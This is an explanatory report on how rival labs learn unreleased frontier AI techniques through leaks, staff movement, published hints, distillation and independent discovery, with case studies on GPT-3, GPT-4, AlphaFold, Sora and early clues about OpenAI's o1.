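# How unreleased frontier AI techniques reach rival labs through leaks, staff movement and independent discovery

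## What a lab can keep private and how rivals can learn it

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the best performance anyone has reached. These companies normally use a new model in-house well before customers can. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a lab can also use a model internally without ever releasing it.

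A lab may have a *capability*, meaning something a finished model can do, that nobody else has. It may also have the *technique* behind it, meaning a method for building or training a model, such as a training recipe, a change to the architecture or a way of preparing data. A *private lead* is the period in which one lab has a technique or capability that rivals lack and the public cannot use. *Internal deployment* is a lab's own use of a model it has not released. Some writers use the phrase more broadly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, even if customers can use the same model.

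The length of a private lead limits what the people inside a lab could gain from it. Any commercial, political or military advantage from being the only one with a capability shrinks or disappears once others have it too, so people there could gain much more from two years alone with a model than from three weeks. Charnock and colleagues list the concentration of power within labs, and misuse of strong internal systems by insiders, among the concerns about internal deployment. How serious those concerns are depends partly on how long rivals take to catch up.

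### How a frontier model gets made

A model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Those strengths are numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts them, and the finished model is stored as a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual steps in developing a model. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, each counted as one FLOP.

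Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for the better attempts. People sometimes judge the attempts, but in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* an automatic check does this, for instance by testing whether a math answer is right or a piece of code runs. Labs use reinforcement learning to build *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer.

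Most of the money a lab spends on computing for research and development goes to experiments. Researchers try an idea on a small model, then on a larger one, to see whether the gain holds at scale. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share that goes to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final runs that produced released models. Over slightly later periods, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

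If most of the bill goes toward finding out what works, a rival that already knows could avoid much of it. The saving is probably smaller than the OpenAI figure suggests. Z.ai is some way behind the frontier and should have plenty to copy, yet it still spent nearly nine-tenths of its research computing on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu themselves consider the evidence on this point inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

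Better techniques also raise *compute efficiency*, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, cites an estimate that this efficiency grew roughly threefold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a lab whose techniques were a year ahead could match its rivals with about a third of their compute.

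### What there is to hide

Weights are probably the easiest of a lab's secrets to guard, because the lab can keep them on a few locked-down servers and the file is big. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who steals the file has a working model at once, without needing to know how the lab built it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model* and ends any private lead in that particular model.

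Techniques are harder to keep secret. A single training recipe may exist in code on laptops, in internal documents and in the memory of everyone who works with it, and a lab usually has to tell many engineers about a technique before it can use it. Some techniques are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, and these can be the valuable ones. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an idea like the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

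A stolen technique also has a different kind of value from a stolen model file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of someone who learned how reinforcement learning from human feedback works before its inventors described it publicly. That person would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward, provided they also had the computing power, data and engineers.

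Labs guard their training data too, and may keep it private longest. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris writes that developers who publish a model's weights still tend not to disclose its data mix. Engineering know-how includes the settings that keep a large training run from crashing and the promising ideas that failed. Much of it may never be written down.

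A lab can even hide the fact that something works. Rivals can use an *existence proof*, the knowledge that something can be done, to decide where to put effort even when the method stays secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

### The routes to a rival

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists open publication, replication, theft and leaks among the ways AI technology spreads. For something that a lab is trying to keep to itself, the main routes are these:

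| Route | What can travel by it | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or theft | Weights, techniques, data, plans | As soon as the thing exists |
| Staff movement | Techniques and know-how, including what failed | As soon as someone who knows leaves |
| Rumor | The fact that something works; techniques short enough to describe in conversation | As soon as insiders talk |
| Published hints | The fact that something works; the outline of a technique | At the first paper, test score or announcement, often before release |
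| Copying from outputs | Part of a capability; clues to the technique | At release, or at the first outside access |
| Independent discovery | The technique or result itself, found afresh | At any time, even before the first lab has it |

Copying from outputs is the only route that has to wait until a rival can use the model. Its main form is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Rivals can also look for signs of how a released model works in its answers, speed and test scores. How much they can learn this way depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a subtle training trick, which may leave no visible trace, with the concept of a reasoning model, which outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

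A lab that gives a few chosen customers early access opens this route before the public release, at least to them. A lab can also release a weaker model than its best one. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large base model, keep it private and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly because rivals could distill the original if it were on sale. In that case, the public release would let rivals copy only the cheaper models.

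The evidence on the earlier routes is mostly expert opinion and anecdote. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways an adversary might obtain a lab's techniques and asked 20 experts how feasible they were. The experts worried most about employees who say too much at a conference or a party, and former employees who remember the techniques. They rated former employees as a feasible source even for an adversary with almost no money or skill. The ratings don't measure how often such leaks happen. The panel also leaned heavily toward security specialists, with only one participant included for expertise in AI research.

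Buck, an outsider, guesses that a technical employee's knowledge closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the company's chief executive knows. Information also spreads through gossip, without anyone changing jobs. Buck often hears about one company from friends at another, and occasionally a researcher volunteers what sounds like an important trade secret. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities also make secrecy harder to maintain. Even so, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release.

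Labs reveal some information themselves. Charnock and colleagues want them to disclose more about the models they use internally, but concede that details of how a lab divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. They propose that labs give sensitive details to regulators and auditors, and publish only summaries or delay publication.

*Independent discovery* means that two groups reach the same technique or result without one learning it from the other. It is often hard to distinguish from a leak. Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them in 2022. They may have run similar experiments or heard about DeepMind's. Mixed cases are probably common. For example, a lab may hear only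 that a result is possible and then work out its own method, which makes its discovery only partly independent.

Learning a technique doesn't give a rival the capability immediately. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a competitor's innovations on release day would still have to launch a new training run, and uses three months as an illustrative length. Adding a post-training technique to a base model the rival already owns could be faster. But if a capability requires a full new run and a rival matches it within a few weeks of its release, the rival almost certainly started before the release, so copying the released model's outputs can't explain why it started.

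### Where the count begins

*Lead time* is the time a rival takes to match a capability. It can be measured from internal existence (when the first lab has a working model with the capability), from announcement, or from public release (when outsiders can use it).

Suppose Lab A finishes a model on January 1 that can do something no other model can. It announces the result on May 1 and opens the model to customers on July 1. On October 1, Lab B has a model that can do the same thing. Lab A's lead time was nine months from when it finished the model, five months from when it announced the result and three months from when it released the model. Its private lead lasted six months, from January to July, because the public could use the capability after that, even though no rival had matched it yet.

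Now suppose Lab B gets there on June 1 and releases its model on September 1. Lab A's private lead lasts five months and ends a month before its own release. Someone who has only the two release dates will see Lab A two months ahead, but can't tell that Lab B had caught up before Lab A's model went on sale. The gap between the dates on which the two models first existed is the gap between releases, plus the time Lab A held its model back, minus the time Lab B did: 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 months.

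Most published figures compare released models. Epoch AI, working from release dates, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap between what each side has in-house is wider than that if closed labs hold their models back for longer than open-weight developers do, and narrower if they hold them back for less time.

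A private lead naturally starts when the capability first exists inside the lab, but this is the hardest starting point to put a date on. It could be the end of pretraining or the later point when post-training has brought the capability out, and labs seldom publish either date. Buck puts the end of pretraining for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, about seven months before release, and counts about ten months of secrecy for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

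## How rivals matched GPT-3 and GPT-4

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It sold access to the model but kept the weights. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier reconstructed what other developers did next. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts a model as "GPT-3-like" if its developer trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 took. By September 2022 Cottier had found 12 such models besides GPT-3 itself. Several came from China and South Korea, and the best-dated ones are these:

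| Model | Developer | Finished | Announced | Months from GPT-3's announcement to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 7 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | about 12 |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | about 18 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | about January 2022 | May 2022 | about 20 |

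The October 2019 date is a low-confidence guess, but an OpenAI employee said the company had held the GPT-3 paper back for months, and Cottier estimates that it could have come out four months sooner. DeepMind, then run separately from Google under the same parent company, waited even longer. It finished Gopher in December 2020 and described it a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The two papers appeared 19 months apart, but if the October 2019 date is right, the models were only about 14 months apart. By the summer of 2021, DeepMind had had a better model than GPT-3 for half a year, though someone relying on publications would have thought it had nothing comparable.

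DeepMind was fast partly because it had started early. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 and told Cottier that work on scaling up language models began soon afterward. He said GPT-3, published in May 2020, "did add an organizational push". This account does not show that Irving brought any details of GPT-3 with him. Google also had the money, chips and engineers. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company could have built such a model before OpenAI did, but might not have made it a priority.

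These two labs, then, had mostly lacked the knowledge that very large language models were worth building. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 brought their work forward by about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. It isn't clear how much of that speedup came from insider knowledge, the paper or the publicity. Most of the publicity came in July 2020, about seven weeks after the paper, when early users began posting code that GPT-3 had written.

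For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, and the second was engineering skill. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. He knew of only two groups that explicitly tried to copy GPT-3. Meta was one, and it had a much cheaper job than OpenAI:

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
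| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain most of the saving, but published methods and free software for training large models also helped. The other group, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, borrowed chips from a cloud company and got only as far as a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Its lead developer estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had enough skill and lacked only chips, which Cottier thought was overconfident.

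Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 on a total compute budget of about $2 million, because they could train efficiently and get it right almost the first time. With $10 million, which would have allowed for more mistakes, a team of about four people could have done it if they had two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion weights.

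Cottier's study found that Meta matched GPT-3 after 23 months, counting from the announcement of GPT-3 to that of OPT-175B, but this figure is probably too short. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a match because it scored within about 2% of GPT-3 on 14 tests, but in January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely much worse overall. The study may also overstate how long rivals took to match GPT-3, since it could count only announced models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, could have matched GPT-3 in-house without appearing in the study.

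OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's method, so rivals had little need for leaks to match it, and Cottier found no sign that leaks played a part.

### The Chinchilla rule

Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. A developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the model's size must therefore halve the training data.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised using most of any extra compute to make models bigger. They said a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should instead grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times as much of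 each. The rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per weight, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

DeepMind tested the rule by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

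The rule has held up despite errors in the original analysis. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that one of DeepMind's three methods of estimating the rule was faulty and disagreed with the other two. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the error in the 2020 advice to its use of small models and its method of counting weights.

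The rule was short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Cottier calculates that a developer who followed it could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, using a model of only about 15 billion weights.

The rule may even have been an open secret among a few labs, given Buck's report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. Buck gives no dates, and the public evidence is mostly about labs that weren't using the rule. DeepMind trained Gopher without it in late 2020, so it probably worked out the rule between then and March 2022, when it published. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained a model with 530 billion weights on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per weight, and published it in 2022. They either hadn't heard of the rule or had heard too late to use it.

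An outside observer, writing in *Is the scaling race finally on* a week after DeepMind's paper, thought the paper explained why nobody had gone far beyond GPT-3's size. That would fit with several labs having quietly changed course, but Microsoft and NVIDIA had built a far larger model, and cost alone could have deterred other labs.

If Buck is right, publication did little to change the relative positions of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It mainly helped other companies, some of which had plenty of compute but had been using it badly.

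### GPT-4

OpenAI was much more secretive about GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023, than it had been about GPT-3 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Fortune, 2023, for the release date). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

The GPT-4 Technical Report showed rivals how far behind they were. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU benchmark, while the best language model from outside OpenAI, tested the same way, scored 70.7%. The report also revealed that OpenAI had accurately predicted one measure of GPT-4's performance, its error at predicting the next token in code, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals learned that such predictions were possible, though not how to make them. Being able to make them greatly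 reduces the risk of a large training run.

By then the model was already several months old. Buck's estimate of seven months between the end of pretraining and release points to August 2022. *GPT 4*, a reference page on the site LifeArchitect.ai, gives the same month, based on OpenAI's statement that it spent eight months on safety work and other refinements before the launch. (August to March is eight months if both are counted.)

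Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were the first rival models widely accepted as comparable to GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, with scores above GPT-4's on most of the tests it reported, and opened it to customers in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus that March.

| Rival's milestone | Months since GPT-4's pretraining ended | Months since GPT-4's release |
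|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra announced | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini Ultra released | 18 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus released | 19 | 12 |

OpenAI's private lead lasted about seven months and ended when OpenAI released GPT-4, before any rival had caught up. The table's figures are upper limits on the lead time, because Google and Anthropic must have had working models before they announced them. The true gap between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra could easily be close to the 14 months between GPT-3 and Gopher, even though OpenAI published GPT-3's method and kept GPT-4's secret.

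### What the leaked architecture was worth

GPT-4's design didn't stay secret for long. Ten days after the release, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion weights, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. On July 10, 2023, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). The article was paywalled, but its contents were on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

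This second account put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion weights, nearly twice Semafor's number, so at least one of the two figures was far off. It also described the model as a "mixture of experts", a design in which parts of the network are split into parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. GPT-4 reportedly had 16 blocks and used two at a time, so each token used only about 280 billion weights. A conventional model of the same total size would need more than six times as much computing per token.

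Google researchers had already publicly described mixture-of-experts models with 1.2 and 1.7 trillion weights in 2021. But Hoffmann and colleagues had noted in 2022 that the design's advantage seemed to shrink in very large models. A rival could learn from the leak that OpenAI had chosen the design anyway, and roughly which settings it had used.

A firm without the compute could have done very little with the circulating details about GPT-4. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, which summarizes them, puts the training run at about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost at least $54 million at an assumed $1 an hour, before any experiments or failed runs. A company with 1,000 of the same chips would have needed more than six years to complete the run.

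Knowing the settings would have shortened that time only a little. Cottier estimates that full disclosure of a GPT-3-like model's settings saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute cost, with an upper estimate of 20%. If the same holds for GPT-4, the company with 1,000 chips would still have needed about five years. The Chinchilla rule saved much more, even though it is far shorter than a full list of settings.

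Smaller firms could still use the design at a smaller scale. In December 2023, five months after the leak, the French startup Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. *Got You*, a history of the period, treats the release as the point when outsiders caught up with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. The leak may have encouraged Mistral, but Google's papers on the design had been public for two years.

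The details could have spared a company with enough compute some experiments and settled some arguments. Patel and Wong called GPT-4 replicable and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match it soon. Google had said in May 2023, two months before their article came out, that Gemini was already in training. If inside knowledge of GPT-4 shaped Gemini's basic design, it probably reached Google before the article and less publicly.

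## How others rebuilt AlphaFold and Sora after seeing only demonstrations

Rivals could use GPT-4, but for some other systems, labs first released only demonstrations. People could see what the system had produced, and sometimes heard a short account of the method, but they couldn't run it or read its code. A rival that caught up during that period had little or nothing to copy from.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

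A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests programs that predict the shape from the chain, using newly solved structures that nobody has published.

DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 protein structure prediction contest, between May and July. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in placing a protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method. DeepMind described its approach in a 30-minute talk on December 1. It promised a paper and the software but set no date.

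David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built the next-best system. Minkyung Baek, a chemist there, "felt like I lost my job at the time", according to Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of a Nature news story. But the talk also gave Baek ideas to try. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they learned from it:

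- AlphaFold 2 reads the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up against each other, where earlier programs used statistics computed from them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers, to relate parts of the chain that are far apart.
- It keeps one track for the sequence and another for the distances between amino acids, and passes information back and forth between them.
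- It then adjusts the positions of atoms directly in 3D, using a network designed to cope with a protein facing any direction.
- DeepMind trained the whole system at once, from the input sequence to the final structure.

Epoch AI notes that DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, training innovations and loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training). Baek and colleagues therefore tried many ways of connecting the parts. Their first success, a two-track network, did considerably better than their CASP14 system. They then added a third track that works on the 3D coordinates at the same time as the other two, whereas AlphaFold 2 processes the coordinates only after it has finished with the sequence and the distances. The three-track network outperformed the two-track one when both were trained on the same data, and the group named it RoseTTAFold.

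By May 15, 2021, five and a half months after the talk, RoseTTAFold was running in an independent blind test. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group posted its paper in June and published it on July 15, the same day DeepMind published its paper and code.

| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on CASP14 proteins (100 = perfect match) | 90.2 | 80.3 |
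| Training compute | about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Training hardware | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days | 64 GPUs for 4 weeks |
| Computing for one prediction, as first described | several GPUs for days | one GPU for about 10 minutes, after a 1.5-hour database search |

Epoch AI read the two scores off a chart and estimated RoseTTAFold's compute from its hardware, so the figures are approximate. Even so, a university could afford this much compute. Training GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much as training AlphaFold 2. Data was no obstacle either, because AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold both learned from tens of thousands of structures that biologists had solved over 50 years (Baek and Baker, 2022, *Deep learning and protein structure modeling*).

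Baek and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from their limited hardware, from design differences or from the heavy computing DeepMind used for each prediction. The heavy computing probably explains little, because Jumper and colleagues later found that they could drop the repeated runs that accounted for much of this computing with almost no loss of accuracy. Baek also pointed to the lab's lack of deep-learning engineers.

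DeepMind had AlphaFold 2 by July 2020 at the latest, at least ten months before anyone else nearly matched it. That near match came five and a half months after the talk. Nobody had fully matched AlphaFold 2 when DeepMind released it, so DeepMind's private lead lasted about a year.

### What the demonstration was worth

A week after the contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had worked on the same problem for over a decade, wrote about the value of an existence proof in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Researchers hadn't known whether a solution would take a year, a decade or a century. AlphaFold 2 showed that one existed, and he thought most of the remaining work was engineering, where specialists know which pieces they need and the question is whether they have the resources.

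AlQuraishi had not expected accuracy like AlphaFold 2's until the end of the 2020s. After reading DeepMind's full paper, he estimated in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach it on their own. If that is right, the talk saved the Baker lab years of work. But the estimate is uncertain, since AlQuraishi had earlier said ten years and a friend had said two. The talk also supplied five ideas along with proof that such accuracy was possible, so it is hard to know how much the proof alone helped.

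A demonstration can also discourage rivals. Baker recalled "doom and gloom" among academics, who wondered how to keep working on a problem that somebody had solved without explaining how. But the secrecy also gave them a reason to continue, because they couldn't use AlphaFold 2 themselves. If DeepMind had released it in December 2020, the Baker lab would have had much less reason to build its substitute, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold doesn't seem to have prompted DeepMind's open release, since AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's papers before publication, says the company had planned the release well before RoseTTAFold appeared.

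The Baker lab may have been heading toward the same design anyway, since several of the five ideas were already in circulation. AlQuraishi had published a model trained end to end, and his group had spent two years on a similar method of refining atoms in 3D. A Facebook team built a network that takes raw alignments as input at about the same time as DeepMind did, apparently independently.

But no outside group had combined the pieces, and the best group's error was nearly three times AlphaFold 2's. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told Science, as quoted by GeekWire. The lab's experience helps explain why it moved so fast, but its accuracy jumped only after its researchers heard the talk.

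### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the system on May 8, 2024, but DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use it only through a website with a daily limit. GEN reported that more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter.

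DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It did so on November 11, according to Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, though only for non-commercial use. Academics had to apply for the weights. By then other groups had begun to release their own versions:

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after the AlphaFold 3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 |
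| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | November 2024 | 6 |
| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | 13 |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold | October 2025 | 17 |

These groups were clearly following DeepMind. MIT describes a "global race" to build a version that companies could use, and says its own researchers started from AlphaFold 3's approach. Unlike the Baker lab in 2020, they had a published method to work from.

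Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 correctly placed 77% of the drug-like molecules in the standard PoseBusters test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. By February 2026, models patterned on AlphaFold 3 had nearly matched it, according to a Nature article quoted in Briefly's *An AlphaFold 4*. But the match was uneven. The blogger Dubach cites results on how antibodies bind to their targets, in which a newer Isomorphic system beat AlphaFold 3 by a factor of 2.3 and Boltz-2 by a factor of 19.8. If both factors come from the same test, AlphaFold 3 was more than eight times better than Boltz-2 on it.

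AlQuraishi, who co-founded OpenFold to make open versions of DeepMind's systems, said in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* that a model's different abilities compete with each other, so it can match AlphaFold 3 on one kind of molecule and fall short on another. Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 had been easier. OpenFold had DeepMind's code to consult and largely succeeded with its first training run.

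Data was the main expense in reproducing AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had trained the model partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and OpenFold had to generate a similar collection. Understanding AI puts the project's total computing cost at about $17 million, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone cost around $15 million. OpenFold would still have had to pay for the dataset even with a complete description of the method.

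### A demonstration without a method

Isomorphic Labs revealed much less about its next system, IsoDDE, which it announced on February 10, 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). A 27-page technical report gave test results but few details of the architecture or training. In one test of how drugs bind to unfamiliar proteins, IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the hardest cases, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3. The company kept the system for itself, and Scientific American reported that open-source developers were guessing at how to achieve similar results.

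IsoDDE came closer than AlphaFold 2 to showing only that a result was possible, without revealing how to achieve it. An open-source counterpart, OpenDDE, followed in July. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) puts its training at about 414,000 GPU-hours, roughly ten times RoseTTAFold's, and reports five weeks for preparing data and seven for training. If the developers started after Isomorphic's announcement, they had only two or three months for everything else. They could save time by building on design elements from AlphaFold 3, so a published method probably helped a great deal even in this case. OpenDDE proves that outsiders could get the resources to train such a system, which is easier than matching IsoDDE's results.

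At least one company says it didn't need the demonstration. Deep Origin (2026) congratulated Isomorphic on "catching up" and said it had shown the same level of performance on the drug-binding test in August 2025, six months before Isomorphic's announcement. That would be independent discovery, though the claim comes from a competitor's press release and covers only one of IsoDDE's abilities. Isomorphic may also have had its result internally by then.

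### Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that generates video from text, on February 15, 2024. Its clips ran for up to a minute, while most public video generators produced only a few seconds. Only selected testers and artists outside OpenAI could use it until December 9.

OpenAI published an outline of the method with the preview. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and it uses a transformer to process small patches of video. Sample clips improved as OpenAI raised the training compute to 4 and then 32 times the starting level. OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size, its training data or the total compute.

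Three rivals opened their own models to the public within five months:

| Model | Developer | First public access | Months after Sora's preview | Clip length at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Kuaishou (China) | June 6, 2024, by waiting list in China | under 4 | about 5 seconds |
| Dream Machine | Luma | June 12, 2024 | 4 | about 5 seconds |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | about July 1, 2024, for paying users | 4½ | 5 or 10 seconds |
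| Sora | OpenAI | December 9, 2024 | 10 | up to 20 seconds |

Kuaishou advertised clips of up to two minutes, but early users got much shorter ones. None of the three had clearly matched Sora's preview at launch. In October 2024 Meta compared its own unreleased video model, Movie Gen, with rival models by showing people pairs of clips. They preferred Movie Gen by wide margins to Runway's and Luma's models, but only narrowly to Sora and to Kling 1.5, a September update. Kling was therefore roughly level with Sora about seven months after the preview. It may have been ahead, because Meta could use only Sora clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

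The argument that rivals were already developing similar systems is stronger for the video generators that followed Sora than for RoseTTAFold. Runway had offered video generators since 2023. William Peebles and Saining Xie had published the idea of a diffusion transformer in December 2022, before Peebles joined OpenAI and co-led the work on Sora. Because training takes so long, a company that released a video generator in June had probably done some of the groundwork before OpenAI showed Sora in February.

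Sora still seems to have influenced how they built their models. Kuaishou said at launch that Kling followed a technical route similar to Sora's. For companies that already wanted to make better video, the preview was good evidence that this design would keep improving with more compute, which is useful to know before paying for a large training run.

If Kling 1.5 did match Sora, OpenAI lost its lead in September, about three months before it released Sora. A week after that release, Google announced Veo 2, which raters in Google's tests preferred to the released version of Sora.

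## What rivals knew about OpenAI's o1 and when

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model to reach the public, on September 12, 2024. By then, outsiders had been collecting clues about it for more than a year from press leaks and OpenAI's papers.

The method now looks fairly simple. OpenAI probably relied mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depended on the final answer. Many outsiders thought OpenAI was doing something more elaborate, either rewarding each step of the reasoning or using *tree search*, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, later matched o1 with Kimi k1.5, which used neither.

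### Papers and rumors before the release

OpenAI had published work on mathematical reasoning well before o1. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* describes an early experiment in which OpenAI paired a small model that wrote solutions with a small "verifier" that judged them. Together they did about as well as a single model with 30 times as many weights. In May 2023, OpenAI reported that on harder problems, a verifier that judged each step worked better than one that judged only the complete solution.

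OpenAI released the step-by-step labels it had used to train the verifier, and one of its researchers, Hunter Lightman, presented the approach in a public talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023). So a rival could learn in mid-2023 that OpenAI was working hard on mathematical reasoning, and could try the published technique with free data. But Understanding AI pointed out that step-by-step checking is harder to automate, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to train on millions of attempts.

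On November 22, 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). An unnamed source said the model could solve certain math problems when given vast computing resources. The source said it performed only at the level of grade-school students, but the result had made researchers very optimistic. The report did not explain how the method worked.

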